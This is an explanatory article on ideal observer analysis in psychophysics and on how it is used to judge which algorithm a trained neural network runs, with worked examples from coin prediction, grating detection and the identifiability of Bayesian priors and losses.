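# Using ideal observer comparisons to identify which algorithm a trained network runs

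## What is an ideal observer?

An ideal observer is a theoretical performer, defined mathematically, that makes the best possible use of the information available in a stated task. An analyst specifies the task exactly, works out the best response to every possible input, and calculates the best average score any observer could reach. Psychologists then give a real observer the same task and compare the two. In *Ideal Observer Theory*, Kersten and Mamassian (2009) trace the modern notion to the 1950s, when Peterson, Birdsall, Fox, Tanner, Swets and others built a general theory of how detectable a signal is in noise. Researchers applied this theory to hearing, then to vision, and by the 1990s to reading, object perception and the control of movement.

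The real observer can also be an artificial neural network. Researchers train a network on a task whose best solution they can calculate, find that its answers closely match the ideal observer's, and often conclude that the network carries out Bayesian inference or some other named procedure. But this evidence only covers which answers the network gives, not how it arrives at them. Researchers studying human perception faced the same problem decades earlier.

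### A task and its best response

An analyst defines an ideal observer by specifying five things. For example, a listener might have to report whether a burst of noise contained a faint tone. The possible *states* of the world are "tone" and "no tone". The *data* are whatever the observer receives, simplified here to a meter that reads either high or low. The *prior* is the probability of each state before the data arrive. In this example, the tone occurs on one trial in eight. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data given each state. Here, the meter reads high on 60% of trials with a tone and on 20% of trials without. The *loss function* is the penalty for each error, such as 5 points for missing a tone and 1 point for reporting a tone that was not there.

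Now the meter reads high. High readings with a tone make up 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075 of all trials, and high readings without a tone make up 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. So a tone is present on 0.075 / 0.25, or 30%, of the trials with a high reading. These probabilities, 30% for a tone and 70% for none, are the *posterior*: the probabilities of the possible states once Bayes' rule has taken the data into account. With s for the state and x for the data, the rule is

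p(s | x) = p(x | s) p(s) / p(x).

The best response depends on the penalty for each error as well as the posterior. Answering "no tone" loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points on average, and answering "tone" loses 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the better answer is "tone", even though the tone is probably absent. If both errors had the same penalty, the better answer would be "no tone". A low reading makes a tone even less probable, so the ideal observer in that version of the task would never report a tone and would miss every one that occurred.

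The general argument has the same shape. A response rule a(x) pairs every possible input with a response, and its average loss is

R(a) = Σₓ p(x) Σₛ p(s | x) L(a(x), s).

*Optimal Estimation in Sensory Systems* (Simoncelli, 2009) explains how to solve the problem by minimizing the inner sum separately for each input x. This is possible if the rule may pair any response with any input, because the response to one input then has no effect on the loss from another. The Bayes-optimal response to x is therefore the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. This is the most probable state when all errors incur the same loss, and the posterior mean when the loss is the squared error of an estimate.

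Simoncelli also warns that an estimator is optimal only relative to a prior, a likelihood, a loss and sometimes the family of rules it is chosen from. A small network may therefore be the best of its kind and still perform worse than the unrestricted solution. The ideal observer also depends on its input. *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) allows the analyst to build known properties of the eye, such as its optics or the spacing of its receptors, into the input. An ideal observer of the light at the pupil has a different score from an ideal observer of the receptors' responses.

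### Sensitivity and efficiency

In a detection task the proportion of correct answers mixes two things: how well an observer can tell the states apart, and how readily it answers "yes". Signal detection theory, the branch of decision theory that grew out of the 1950s work, separates them. The theory assumes that each trial produces a value on some internal scale, that the values form one bell curve when the signal is absent and another when it is present, and that the observer answers "yes" whenever the value passes a criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. For curves of equal width it follows from two measurable rates, by a formula that also appears in the ASA Standards for acoustics:

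d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

A listener who detects 73% of tones and reports a tone on 27% of the trials without one has a d′ of about 1.2. A more cautious listener with 50% hits and 12% false alarms also has a d′ of about 1.2, but is right less often when tones and blanks are equally common. Both hear the tones about equally well, but they use different criteria for reporting one.

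Efficiency compares a real observer's sensitivity with the ideal observer's on the same task:

η = (d′ real / d′ ideal)².

If the listener reaches a d′ of 1.2 where the ideal observer reaches 2.0, efficiency is (1.2 / 2.0)² = 0.36. When an observer averages n independent noisy samples, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of n, so d′ squared grows in proportion to n. An efficiency of 0.36 therefore means the listener does as well as an ideal observer that received only 36% of the samples. Kersten and Mamassian put the ideal observer on top of the fraction because they compare the signal strengths that each observer needs to reach equal performance. In this example, the ideal observer needs only 0.6 of the listener's signal strength, and 0.6 squared is again 0.36.

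The measure corrects for task difficulty, so a person who uses nearly all the available information to get 60% right on a hard task scores higher than one who uses less than half of it to get 90% right on an easy task.

### Why the ideal is a benchmark

The analyst derives the ideal observer from the task alone, without reference to the listener's ears or brain, and usually with no free parameters to fit. Geisler and colleagues state that it "is not meant to be a model of real observers", and in most tasks it would be a poor one. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, note that ideal observers usually do much better than people. This is partly because the ideal observer is built from the exact process the experimenter used to generate the stimuli, while human vision is adapted to natural scenes rather than laboratory displays.

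An ideal observer benchmark can still rule out mechanisms that lose too much information to achieve the measured score. In the early 1960s, Horace Barlow found that people judge faint lights at night so efficiently that any explanation that requires the retina to absorb more than a few photons must be wrong. There are finer methods for analysing a shortfall from the ideal, but the benchmark alone cannot rule out any mechanism that loses little enough information to achieve the measured score.

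Researchers also use ideal observers as models of behaviour, often with simplifying assumptions about how the data arise. Such models can predict responses well, but they don't identify the computation that produces those responses. As Simoncelli points out, an optimal estimator is a fixed function from measurements to estimates. If the prior, likelihood and loss never change, a brain could learn that function from examples without ever representing a probability.

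The vision scientist David Marr supplied the vocabulary for this distinction in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as the example. The most abstract level is the operation the register performs, which is addition: it maps 3 and 4 to 7. Addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers and shops expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the goods should not change the total. The next level is how the register represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to add them. It might use Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a sum exceeds 9, or it might use binary numerals and different steps. The lowest level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. Different devices may use the same algorithm, as when a child adding with a pencil carries digits the same way an electronic register does.

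An ideal observer specifies a *function*, meaning which output goes with which input. An *algorithm* is the sequence of steps that produces the output, and the physical implementation is whatever carries out those steps. Marr held that these three levels constrain one another only loosely, so that many different algorithms can compute the same function and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm.

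### Trained networks

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the total. The units' outputs for a given input are the network's *activations*. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each intended to lower the average loss on a set of examples. Yuille and Kersten describe a network as a decision rule determined by its weights, and training as a search for the rule with the lowest average loss. Decision theory uses the same criterion to define the ideal observer.

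The *transformer* is the network design used in most large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens as input, such as pieces of words or, in a laboratory task, coin tosses. In each layer, an operation called attention combines the activations at one position with those at earlier positions. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token.

A network's weights usually stay fixed after training, but its predictions can still adapt to the examples in its input, which is called *in-context learning*. Suppose a transformer was trained on sequences of tosses from thousands of different coins and now receives 32 tosses of a new coin, mostly tails. Its next prediction will favor tails, even though its weights haven't changed.

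Because such a network outputs probabilities, a comparison with an ideal observer needs a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the average extra loss, in bits, of an observer that predicts with q instead of p when the outcomes y follow p. The loss for each outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the observer gave it. The divergence is zero only when p and q are equal.

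### One coin and three procedures

Someone picks a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, tosses it n times and gets k heads. The observer must state a probability that the next toss will be heads, under the logarithmic loss just described. The state is θ, the data are the tosses, the prior is uniform, and the likelihood of a particular sequence is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Because the prior is uniform, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood.

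The best prediction is the *posterior predictive*: the prediction that each possible θ would make, averaged over the posterior. Any other answer adds a KL divergence to the expected loss. Here it equals the posterior mean of θ,

∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ / ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = (k + 1) / (n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. It works as if the observer had seen one extra head and one extra tail before the tossing began. For 5 heads in 32 tosses it gives 6/34, or about 0.176. The raw frequency, 5/32 or 0.156, is the most probable value of θ but not the best prediction; its KL divergence from the ideal is about 0.002 bits. To go on predicting 1/2 would cost about 0.33 bits.

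At least three procedures produce these predictions.

- **The grid.** Lay out a thousand evenly spaced candidate values of θ between 0 and 1 and give each the same weight. After every head, multiply each candidate's weight by θ; after every tail, multiply it by 1 − θ. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one. To predict, average the candidates according to their weights.
- **The counter.** Keep two tallies, heads and tosses. To predict, add one to the number of heads, add two to the number of tosses, and divide.
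- **The table.** Write down in advance the right prediction for every possible pair of tallies. For sequences of up to 32 tosses this takes 561 entries. To predict, find the entry for the current pair and read it out.

After 5 heads in 32 tosses, all three give 0.176, and they agree as closely on every other sequence of 32 or fewer tosses. The grid is an approximation, but a finer grid can make its error as small as needed. Only the grid calculates a posterior. The counter does two additions and a division, and the table does no arithmetic on its tallies. All three compute the same function, so a perfect match with the ideal observer is equally good evidence for each.

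*From Markov to Laplace* (2025) studies a closely related task. In one experiment, it trained Mamba, a network that carries a running summary of the sequence forward instead of using attention, on random sequences in which each symbol's probability depends on what came before. The ideal predictor for these sequences is a version of Laplace's rule. The training probabilities came from the lower half of the range and the test probabilities from the upper half. The network's loss still converged to the optimum, but its early predictions on a test sequence were far from the ideal ones, and the gap closed only as the sequence went on. With enough data, almost any sensible estimator ends up near the ideal, so a good average over long sequences is weak evidence about which function the network computes, and even weaker evidence about which algorithm it runs.

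Testing a system on more than 32 tosses might show whether it runs the grid, the counter or the table, since the table has no entry for a thirty-third toss. More sequences of up to 32 tosses would not help, because all three make the same predictions for them. Marr expected different algorithms to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or deprives them of information. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes mainly because of evidence from human perception, although they still ascribed the same function to the brain.

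An investigator can also examine a network's internal activations. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained small networks to estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy signals, a task with a known posterior, and then trained separate decoders on the activations. The decoders could recover the posterior reasonably well. They could also recover the raw inputs about as well as from a "copycat" network that passes its inputs along, which suggests that the trained networks had reformatted the data instead of reducing them to a posterior. In the coin example, this is closer to recording every toss than to keeping a tally. This conclusion depends on a strict standard, since a network might compute a posterior and also keep its inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel tested for that possibility too, by checking whether a linear decoder could extract the posterior, and did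 not find it consistently across their tasks.

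## What can a shortfall from the ideal reveal?

In 1958 Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall introduced what became the standard measure of efficiency in psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. The measure corrects for task difficulty. Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009) point out in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency* that any difference in efficiency between two tasks must therefore come from the observer.

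Psychophysicists learned more from departures from the ideal than from matches to it, because a perfect score is consistent with every procedure that loses no information. An observer with an efficiency of 30% has lost specific information, and experimenters can work out where the loss occurs by changing the stimulus and seeing whether it grows or shrinks.

### Adding the eye to the ideal

*Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations* (Geisler, 1989) describes a way to find where in the visual system information is lost. The analyst first describes the two stimuli that an observer must tell apart, including their random variation, since even a perfectly steady lamp delivers a slightly different number of photons each time. The analyst then builds a quantitative model of one stage of the eye, such as the optics, which blur the image, and calculates the best possible performance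 using only that stage's output. The drop in best possible performance from before the stage to after it measures what the stage loses. Any remaining gap between a person's performance and the ideal observer's at the last modelled stage must come from later processing.

For two known stimuli, a and b, the ideal observer at the receptors is surprisingly simple. Suppose that receptor i absorbs aᵢ photons on average from stimulus a and bᵢ from stimulus b. On a given trial it absorbs Zᵢ. The ideal observer computes

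Z = Σᵢ Zᵢ ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

and answers "b" if the total exceeds a criterion. A receptor that absorbs equally many photons from both stimuli has a weight of zero, because its count cannot help. Geisler calls the whole pattern of weights the ideal receptive field. Each pair of stimuli has its own.

Geisler applied the method to detecting gratings, which are patches of blurred light and dark stripes. Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the lowest contrast an observer can reliably detect. In Geisler's calculations every patch had seven stripe cycles, so patches with finer stripes were smaller and sent fewer photons to the eye. This alone makes the ideal observer's sensitivity at the front of the eye inversely proportional to the fineness of the stripes. Light lost inside the eye and in the receptors' pigments lowers sensitivity by the same factor for all patches. Receptor width and optical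 blur lower it further for fine stripes.

In 1987 Banks, Geisler and Bennett measured two people's sensitivity to such gratings, from 5 to 40 cycles per degree of visual angle and at three light levels. The measured curves had almost exactly the predicted shape but were 20 to 30 times lower than predicted. The optics and receptors therefore explain why finer gratings are harder to see in this range, and later processing reduces sensitivity by a roughly constant factor. A 25-fold loss of sensitivity corresponds to an efficiency of 1/625, which means the ideal observer could match human sensitivity with only 0.16% of the light.

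Earlier researchers had concluded that the nervous system weakens fine detail much more than coarse detail. They had used large gratings of a fixed size, so finer stripes meant more cycles. The ideal observer combines information from every cycle, but people combine it from only a limited number, so they fall further behind as the stripes become finer. Both results are correct, and together they are evidence of this limit. Geisler reports a later experiment that reduced the gap to a factor of about 4 by using fewer cycles and adding a faint grating to both of the stimuli people compared.

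Below about 3 cycles per degree, the human and ideal sensitivity curves no longer have the same shape. People become less sensitive to very coarse gratings while the ideal observer does not, so something in the nervous system must cause the decline.

A second result removed the need for the special brain circuits that several researchers had proposed for working out positions between receptors. These circuits seemed necessary to explain how people can detect a change of about 11 seconds of arc (a second is 1/3600 of a degree) in the distance between two points of light that are 3 minutes (180 seconds) apart. A receptor at the centre of the retina is about 30 seconds wide, and people need a separation of about 48 seconds to tell two points from one.

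Geisler found that the ideal observer at the receptors is also much better at detecting a shift in a point's position than at telling two points from one. Moving a blurred point slightly changes the receptors' photon counts in proportion to the movement. Splitting one point into two moves half of the light each way, so these changes largely cancel, leaving a much smaller change proportional to the square of the separation. The advantage is already present in the light that reaches the receptors, and processing of constant efficiency could preserve it. But people's judgements get worse when the points are more than about 10 minutes of arc apart, while the ideal observer's do not, so that decline needs an explanation in the brain.

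Close agreement with an ideal observer that already includes the eye's losses can also rule out a mechanism. Whether people can see a very small spot of light depends only on its total energy, not its size. The largest area for which this holds was 5.0 square minutes of arc for people and 5.4 for the ideal observer, equal within experimental error. Geisler calculates that the human figure would be at least 10 if nerve cells pooled light over an area as large as the optical blur.

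### Separating noise from poor use of the stimulus

Sequential analysis needs a model of each stage. Three other methods need only the observer's answers, and a made-up example shows what each isolates.

An observer looks at two patches and must report whether the left one has brightened by an amount s. The brightness of each patch also varies randomly from trial to trial, with variance σ². The ideal observer ignores the right patch and has d′² = s²/σ². A less efficient observer adds the two patches together, and random activity in their nervous system adds noise with a variance of 8. For this observer,

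d′² = s² / (2σ² + 8).

When σ² is 4, efficiency is 4/16, or 0.25. The experimenter knows this figure but not the two causes behind it.

In the equivalent noise method, the experimenter varies the noise variance σ² in the patches and finds the signal s that the observer needs to reach a d′ of 1. In this example, the observer's line is s² = 2σ² + 8, and the ideal observer's is s² = σ². The observer's slope of 2 reflects poor use of the stimulus, because it remains however strong the external noise becomes. The line's height of 8 at σ² = 0 reflects internal noise. Dividing that height by the slope gives an *equivalent internal noise* of 4, which is the variance that the experimenter would have to add to each patch to match the effect of the observer's own noise. Geisler notes that vision researchers also add strong noise to images to swamp photon noise and other early losses, so that any remaining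 shortfall may reflect processing in the cortex.

The method can mislead if internal noise grows along with external noise. If the variance of the internal noise were always 2σ² instead of 8, the line would be s² = 4σ². This line passes through zero, so the whole loss would look like poor use of the stimulus.

**Repeated trials.** To catch this error, the experimenter shows exactly the same noisy patches twice, some time apart, and counts how often the two answers agree. Systematic errors recur and random ones often do not. Let ρ be the share of the variance in the observer's internal total that comes from the patches. On trials without a signal, if the observer answers "yes" half the time and all the noise is normally distributed, the proportion of matching answers is

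½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

In the example, ρ is 8/16, so the two answers agree on two thirds of trials. An observer with no internal noise would always repeat their earlier answer, and one who ignored the patches would repeat it half the time. A ρ of one half also means that internal noise has halved d′². Without that noise, efficiency would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The remaining shortfall, from 0.5 to 1, is systematic.

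**Classification images.** The experimenter can then look for the cause of the systematic part. Using only trials without a signal, they take each patch's average brightness when the observer answered "yes" and subtract its average when the observer answered "no". A patch that influences the observer tends to be brighter on "yes" trials. In the example, the difference is about 1.6 units for each patch, whereas for the ideal observer it would be about 3.2 on the left and zero on the right. The observer is mistakenly giving the irrelevant right patch as much weight as the relevant left one.

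The same calculation can be done for every pixel of an image to produce a map, although this needs many more trials. If the observer bases each answer on a weighted sum of the pixels, and the noise is normally distributed and independent from pixel to pixel, the map is proportional to the weights. Internal noise makes the map fainter without changing its shape. But the method can miss other procedures entirely. An observer who answered "yes" whenever the left patch was unusually bright or unusually dark would have a blank map, because the bright and dark trials would cancel.

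All three methods also work for neural networks, though some results mean something different. Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences. Repeated trials would therefore show perfect agreement, and the whole shortfall is systematic. It is more useful to train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and test them on identical images. Errors that the copies share point to the network's design or its training data, while errors that differ between copies point to chance events in training.

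Researchers can also measure equivalent noise in a deterministic network, but it would reflect something other than random activity, perhaps a step that sets weak signals to zero. Classification images are easier to make for networks, which can complete millions of trials. Researchers can also calculate directly how much each pixel affects the output. In a network that computes a single weighted sum, these effects are the weights. In most networks, the effects change from one image to the next, and a classification image shows only their average.

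### Beating an ideal observer that has less information

Analysts can also withhold information from the ideal observer. Gold and colleagues give the example of a task with three-dimensional objects in which the ideal observer has only two-dimensional information. Its score is the highest anyone could reach with that information, so a person who does better must be using some of what the analyst withheld.

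Suppose that people see a different picture with each eye and have to judge which of two shapes is nearer, and that neither picture alone contains any clue. The best possible observer with only one of the pictures would be right half the time, so a person who is right 80% of the time must be combining the two. This inference from behaviour to mechanism is valid because it excludes every mechanism that uses only one picture, but it doesn't identify how the person combines them.

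Scoring above the restricted ideal shows that a person uses the extra information only if the restricted observer is optimal and the experiment contains no other clues, such as a pattern in the order of the trials. A score below the restricted ideal doesn't show that the person ignores the extra information, because they might be using it inefficiently.

The argument applies unchanged to networks. If a network detects a pattern better than an ideal observer that can examine only one small region of each image, we can conclude without looking at the network's activations that it must combine information from several regions.

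### An image network with a known ideal

Reith and Wandell (2020), in *A Convolutional Neural Network Reaches Optimal Sensitivity*, compared image networks with an ideal observer that they could calculate exactly. They mainly tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer *convolutional* network, which applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. They simulated a camera whose only source of randomness was photon noise. They trained the network to report whether a known pattern was present, using 300,000 images for each pattern and contrast, and measured the contrast it needed to reach a d′ of 1.5.

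The table gives ResNet-18's contrast sensitivity as a share of the ideal observer's. The efficiencies are the squares of those shares.

| Pattern | Share of ideal sensitivity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 97% | 0.94 |
| Faces | 94% | 0.89 |
| Repetitive textures | 82% | 0.67 |
| Irregular textures | about 40% | 0.16 |
| Grating with scrambled pixels | about 30% | 0.09 |

The scrambled grating is the most informative case. Reith and Wandell moved the pixels of a grating to random positions and retrained ResNet-18 on the result. Scrambling did not affect the ideal observer's performance, because its weighted sum has one weight per pixel and the weights move with the pixels. But ResNet-18 lost most of its sensitivity. Its learning must therefore depend on how neighbouring pixels relate, which fits a design built from small filters.

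This finding concerns what the network readily learns. The copy trained on ordinary gratings might still compute something close to the ideal weighted sum, but its score alone is not enough to tell.

Reith and Wandell also tested a linear support vector machine, a simpler method that learns one weight per pixel. The ideal rule for these tasks has exactly that form, so the support vector machine could in principle have matched the ideal observer. It was still 63% less sensitive on gratings, and more training images did not close the gap. Evidently, training does not always find the best rule, even when the model can represent it. On the scrambled grating, however, the support vector machine did better than ResNet-18.

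In many realistic tasks nobody can calculate the ideal observer, because the probability of each possible image is too complicated, so researchers use a trained network as the benchmark for other networks. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) describes a common substitute, a convolutional network trained on the task with layers added until its detection performance stops improving. But *Limitations of CNNs for approximating the ideal observer* reports cases in which a reversible linear transformation of the images makes such a network worse. A reversible transformation, such as scrambling the pixels, destroys no information, so it cannot change the ideal observer's score. The score at which a network stops improving may therefore be the limit of convolutional networks rather than the limit of the task.

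### Decoding a network layer by layer

Neuroscientists apply the ideal observer to recordings from nerve cells as well as to behaviour. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* defines it as an experimenter's optimal procedure for decoding a stimulus, a decision or a behavioural outcome from sensory activity. An experimenter records only a small fraction of the cells in a living brain, but can record every activation in a network and repeat Geisler's analysis at each layer, using the exact weights in place of a model of the eye.

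Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did this in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* for networks that remove noise from simulated medical images. They tested whether a faint known signal, standing in for something a doctor might look for, survives the denoising. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a decoder scores a random image with the signal higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

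In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested purely linear networks with a decoder that approximated the best possible linear one. The decoder reached an AUC of 0.6376 on the original noisy images. In a 15-layer network, the AUC was the same at the intermediate layers they reported, then fell to 0.6158 at the last layer. If the decoder's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this drop is a loss of about 30% of d′ squared. The last layer merges 32 processed versions of the image into one and loses some of the information that distinguished the signal. In a three-layer network, the last layer caused no measurable loss.

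Li and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. Deeper ones produced images closer to the noise-free originals, but the best decoders detected the signal less reliably in those images. Training had rewarded accuracy averaged over all pixels, and a small, faint signal contributes very little to that average. *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising* (2022) showed that the loss of detectability occurred in the last few layers, however deep the network was. When the researchers added the detection task to the training, detection improved and the conventional measures of image quality got worse.

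The choice of decoder affects what a layer-by-layer analysis can show. Processing cannot add information about the signal that the input lacked, so an ideal decoder can never do better on a later layer than on the original image, although a limited decoder can. Li and colleagues found that a small three-layer detection network performed better on some cleaned images than on the noisy originals, because the cleaning made the signal easier for that network to find without adding information. So when a decoder's score rises from layer to layer, the network is putting information into a form that the decoder can use more easily. Even a perfect decoder measures only what information is available in a layer. Experiments that change the activations are needed to test whether the network uses that information.

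Recording every unit can also reveal departures from the ideal that are not visible in behaviour. In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024) studied networks that detect a target with the help of a cue. In one task, the target is a tilted line on the left or right of an image, and a box appears on one side as the cue. When a target is present, it is inside the box 80% of the time. Like people, the networks detected targets better inside the box than outside it, and this advantage was similar in size to the ideal observer's.

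In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025), the same three researchers examined all 1.8 million units of ten such networks. The ideal observer evaluates the evidence at each location, weights it by the probability that the cue implies, and adds the results. The networks did something similar, but with more gradual transitions between stages. They also had three mechanisms that the ideal observer lacks. Some units, for example, responded more strongly to a target on one side and less strongly to a target on the other. The researchers then found cells that respond this way in existing recordings from mouse brains.

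Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, doubt that these mechanisms explain human attention in general. In some experiments, people see a cue to one location, then a second cue that indicates with certainty which location to report. An ideal observer with unlimited processing would ignore the first cue, because the second makes it useless. People still do better at the location the first cue indicated and worse elsewhere. Training a network on this task would not reward it for using the first cue, so Chapman and Denison, like the networks' designers, would not expect it to show the human pattern.

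## Can behaviour reveal the prior, the noise and the loss?

An experimenter may want to infer a Bayesian observer's prior, likelihood and loss function from only the stimuli and responses, for example to learn what people expect to see or which errors they try hardest to avoid. Researchers also try to recover a trained network's implicit prior this way. But quite different combinations of prior, likelihood and loss function can produce the same responses, so even unlimited data may not determine which combination the observer uses.

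### Two listeners who always agree

Two listeners must each report whether they heard sound A or sound B. One believes that A is four times as probable as B and minds both errors equally. The other believes that A and B are equally probable, but minds missing an A four times as much as missing a B. If p is the prior probability of each sound and c is the cost of missing it, a Bayesian listener answers "A" when

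p(A) p(x | A) c(A) > p(B) p(x | B) c(B).

For both listeners, p(A) c(A) is four times p(B) c(B), so both answer "A" whenever the data are more than a quarter as probable under A as under B. They give the same answer to every possible sound, so no number of trials can reveal which listener has the lopsided prior.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, give the general form of this ambiguity. A Bayesian observer's estimate of a stimulus s from a measurement x is the value ŝ that minimizes

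∫ p(x | s) p(s) L(ŝ, s) ds.

We can multiply the prior by a function φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the loss by φ₃(s) without changing the observer's behaviour, as long as the product φ₁(s) φ₂(s) φ₃(s) equals the same positive constant for every s. The integral for every candidate estimate is then multiplied by that constant, so the same candidate still has the lowest expected loss. The first listener becomes the second when φ₁ is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, φ₂ is 1 for both, and φ₃ is 4 for A and 1 for B, which gives a product of 2.5 in each case.

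Acerbi and colleagues list three kinds of constraint that can reduce the ambiguity. An analyst can require the likelihood to come from a particular noise model, assume that people adopt the loss built into the experiment's reward scheme, or take measurements in other conditions or separate experiments. A noise model helps because its probabilities must add up to 1 over all measurements in every state, so φ₂ cannot vary with s. If the analyst also assumes that the loss depends only on the difference between the estimate and the truth, φ₃ cannot vary either, and this exact trade-off disappears, although others remain.

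### Choosing an experiment by simulation

Acerbi and colleagues also developed a way to predict, before running an experiment, how well it will recover an observer's components. They specify a reference observer and search for rivals whose responses would be hard to distinguish from its responses. The expected evidence against a rival grows in proportion to the number of trials and to the KL divergence between the two observers' responses, so even a long experiment may not rule out a rival with a tiny divergence.

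In one simulated task, the observer sees two flashes and reproduces the interval between them with a mouse click. The intervals come from a short range (494 to 847 milliseconds) or a long one (847 to 1,200). Acerbi and colleagues gave the reference observer sensory noise of about 10% of the interval and motor noise (variability in the click) of about 7%. They compared four designs, each with 1,000 trials in total. The table gives the estimated probability that each design would recover the short-range prior most accurately.

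| Design | Probability of being best |
|---|---|
| Both ranges, 500 trials each | 0.06 |
| Short range only, 1,000 trials | 0.13 |
| Both ranges, with feedback that encourages a narrow loss function | 0.02 |
| Both ranges, with motor noise already known | 0.79 |

In the basic design with both ranges, the recovered prior had roughly the right mean but was much too narrow. The cause was a trade-off between sensory and motor noise, which a simplified case can explain. Suppose that all noise is normally distributed with constant variance, which is nearly true of time intervals on a logarithmic scale, and that the observer reports the posterior mean. Let the sensory noise have variance σ², the prior σ₀² and the motor noise τ². The observer's estimate then shifts by

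w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

for each unit by which the measurement shifts, and the variance of the responses to a fixed stimulus is w²σ² + τ².

An observer with σ² = 4, σ₀² = 4 and τ² = 3 has a w of 1/2 and a response variance of 4. So does an observer with σ² = 12, σ₀² = 12 and τ² = 1. If their priors have the same mean, these two observers respond identically, although the variance of one prior is three times that of the other. A separate measurement of motor noise would distinguish them, and so would a second level of sensory noise. If a fainter stimulus triples the sensory variance, w falls to 1/4 for both observers, but the response variance becomes 3.75 for the first and 3.25 for the second.

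When the loss function was narrow, the simulated data barely constrained its width, and the error carried over to the estimated prior. This result is less intuitive, because an observer who aims for exact answers might seem easier to analyse. Acerbi and colleagues suggest that claims about the losses people use in interval timing may need independent support.

The problem is worse in some tasks than in others. When Acerbi and colleagues simulated speed perception at two levels of contrast, they could recover the observer's prior for slow speeds fairly reliably. They could do so even without the usual assumption that observers know how noisy their own measurements are.

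### Why people aim short

A person who keeps throwing a bean bag short of the target may believe that targets are usually close, or may dislike overshooting. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of ambiguity. Inverse decision-making means inferring an observer's beliefs and loss function from its actions. It is slow because the analyst has to solve the observer's decision problem again for every combination of beliefs and loss function they consider. Straub and colleagues trained a small neural network to approximate the best action for any combination, which let them test many combinations quickly.

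In 100 simulated datasets, fixing either the prior mean or the penalty for overshooting at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate than when both were unknown. In a related simulation that penalised effort instead of overshooting, 45 trials at each of two levels of sensory noise gave more precise estimates of both the prior mean and the penalty than 90 trials at one level. The prior has more influence on the posterior when the sensory evidence is poor, whereas the penalty affects only which action the observer chooses once it has a posterior.

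The ambiguity also appears in human data. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from individual participants in three published experiments. For a participant who had to produce forces of a given strength, the inferred prior mean depended heavily on the assumed cost function. For one who slid a virtual puck to a target, they could not distinguish between the cost functions from the data. For one who threw bean bags, the inferred prior means varied less and were close to the true average distance.

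### When one noise level is not enough

These results come from particular tasks and particular shapes of prior. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, proved more general results that allow the prior to be any smooth function. Their observer estimates a single quantity θ, such as the tilt of a bar, from a noisy internal measurement

m = F(θ) + δ,

where δ is normally distributed with variance σ². F is the *encoding*, a smooth function that converts the stimulus into an internal signal. Where F is steep, a small change in tilt makes a large difference to the signal, so the observer can detect it more easily. The *Fisher information*, J(θ) = F′(θ)² / σ², measures this precision.

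The loss is the size of the error raised to a power p, which Hahn and colleagues call an Lp loss. Squared error has p = 2, and absolute error has p = 1. Larger values of p penalize large errors more heavily. As p approaches zero, the penalty becomes the same for any error, however small, and the best estimate is the most probable value of θ.

The encoding is the easiest component to recover. With small noise, a larger measurement leads to a larger estimate whatever the prior and loss. So if the experimenter shows a stimulus θ and a slightly larger one θ + h, the probability that the second response is larger depends only on the encoding. In the absence of motor noise,

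√J(θ) ≈ 2√π · d/dh P(response to θ + h > response to θ), at h = 0.

The prior comes from the observer's *bias*, the average difference between its estimates and the truth. For squared error and small noise,

bias(θ) = (1 / J(θ)) · (log p(θ))′ + (1 / J(θ))′.

The first term pulls estimates towards more probable values, more strongly where the encoding is imprecise. The second pushes them towards values encoded less precisely. An experimenter who has measured the bias and knows J can solve for the slope of log p(θ), and so reconstruct the prior. Hahn and colleagues prove that this works for any known Lp loss. In their simulations, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of the prior and the encoding. Greater noise blurred the details of the prior but not the encoding.

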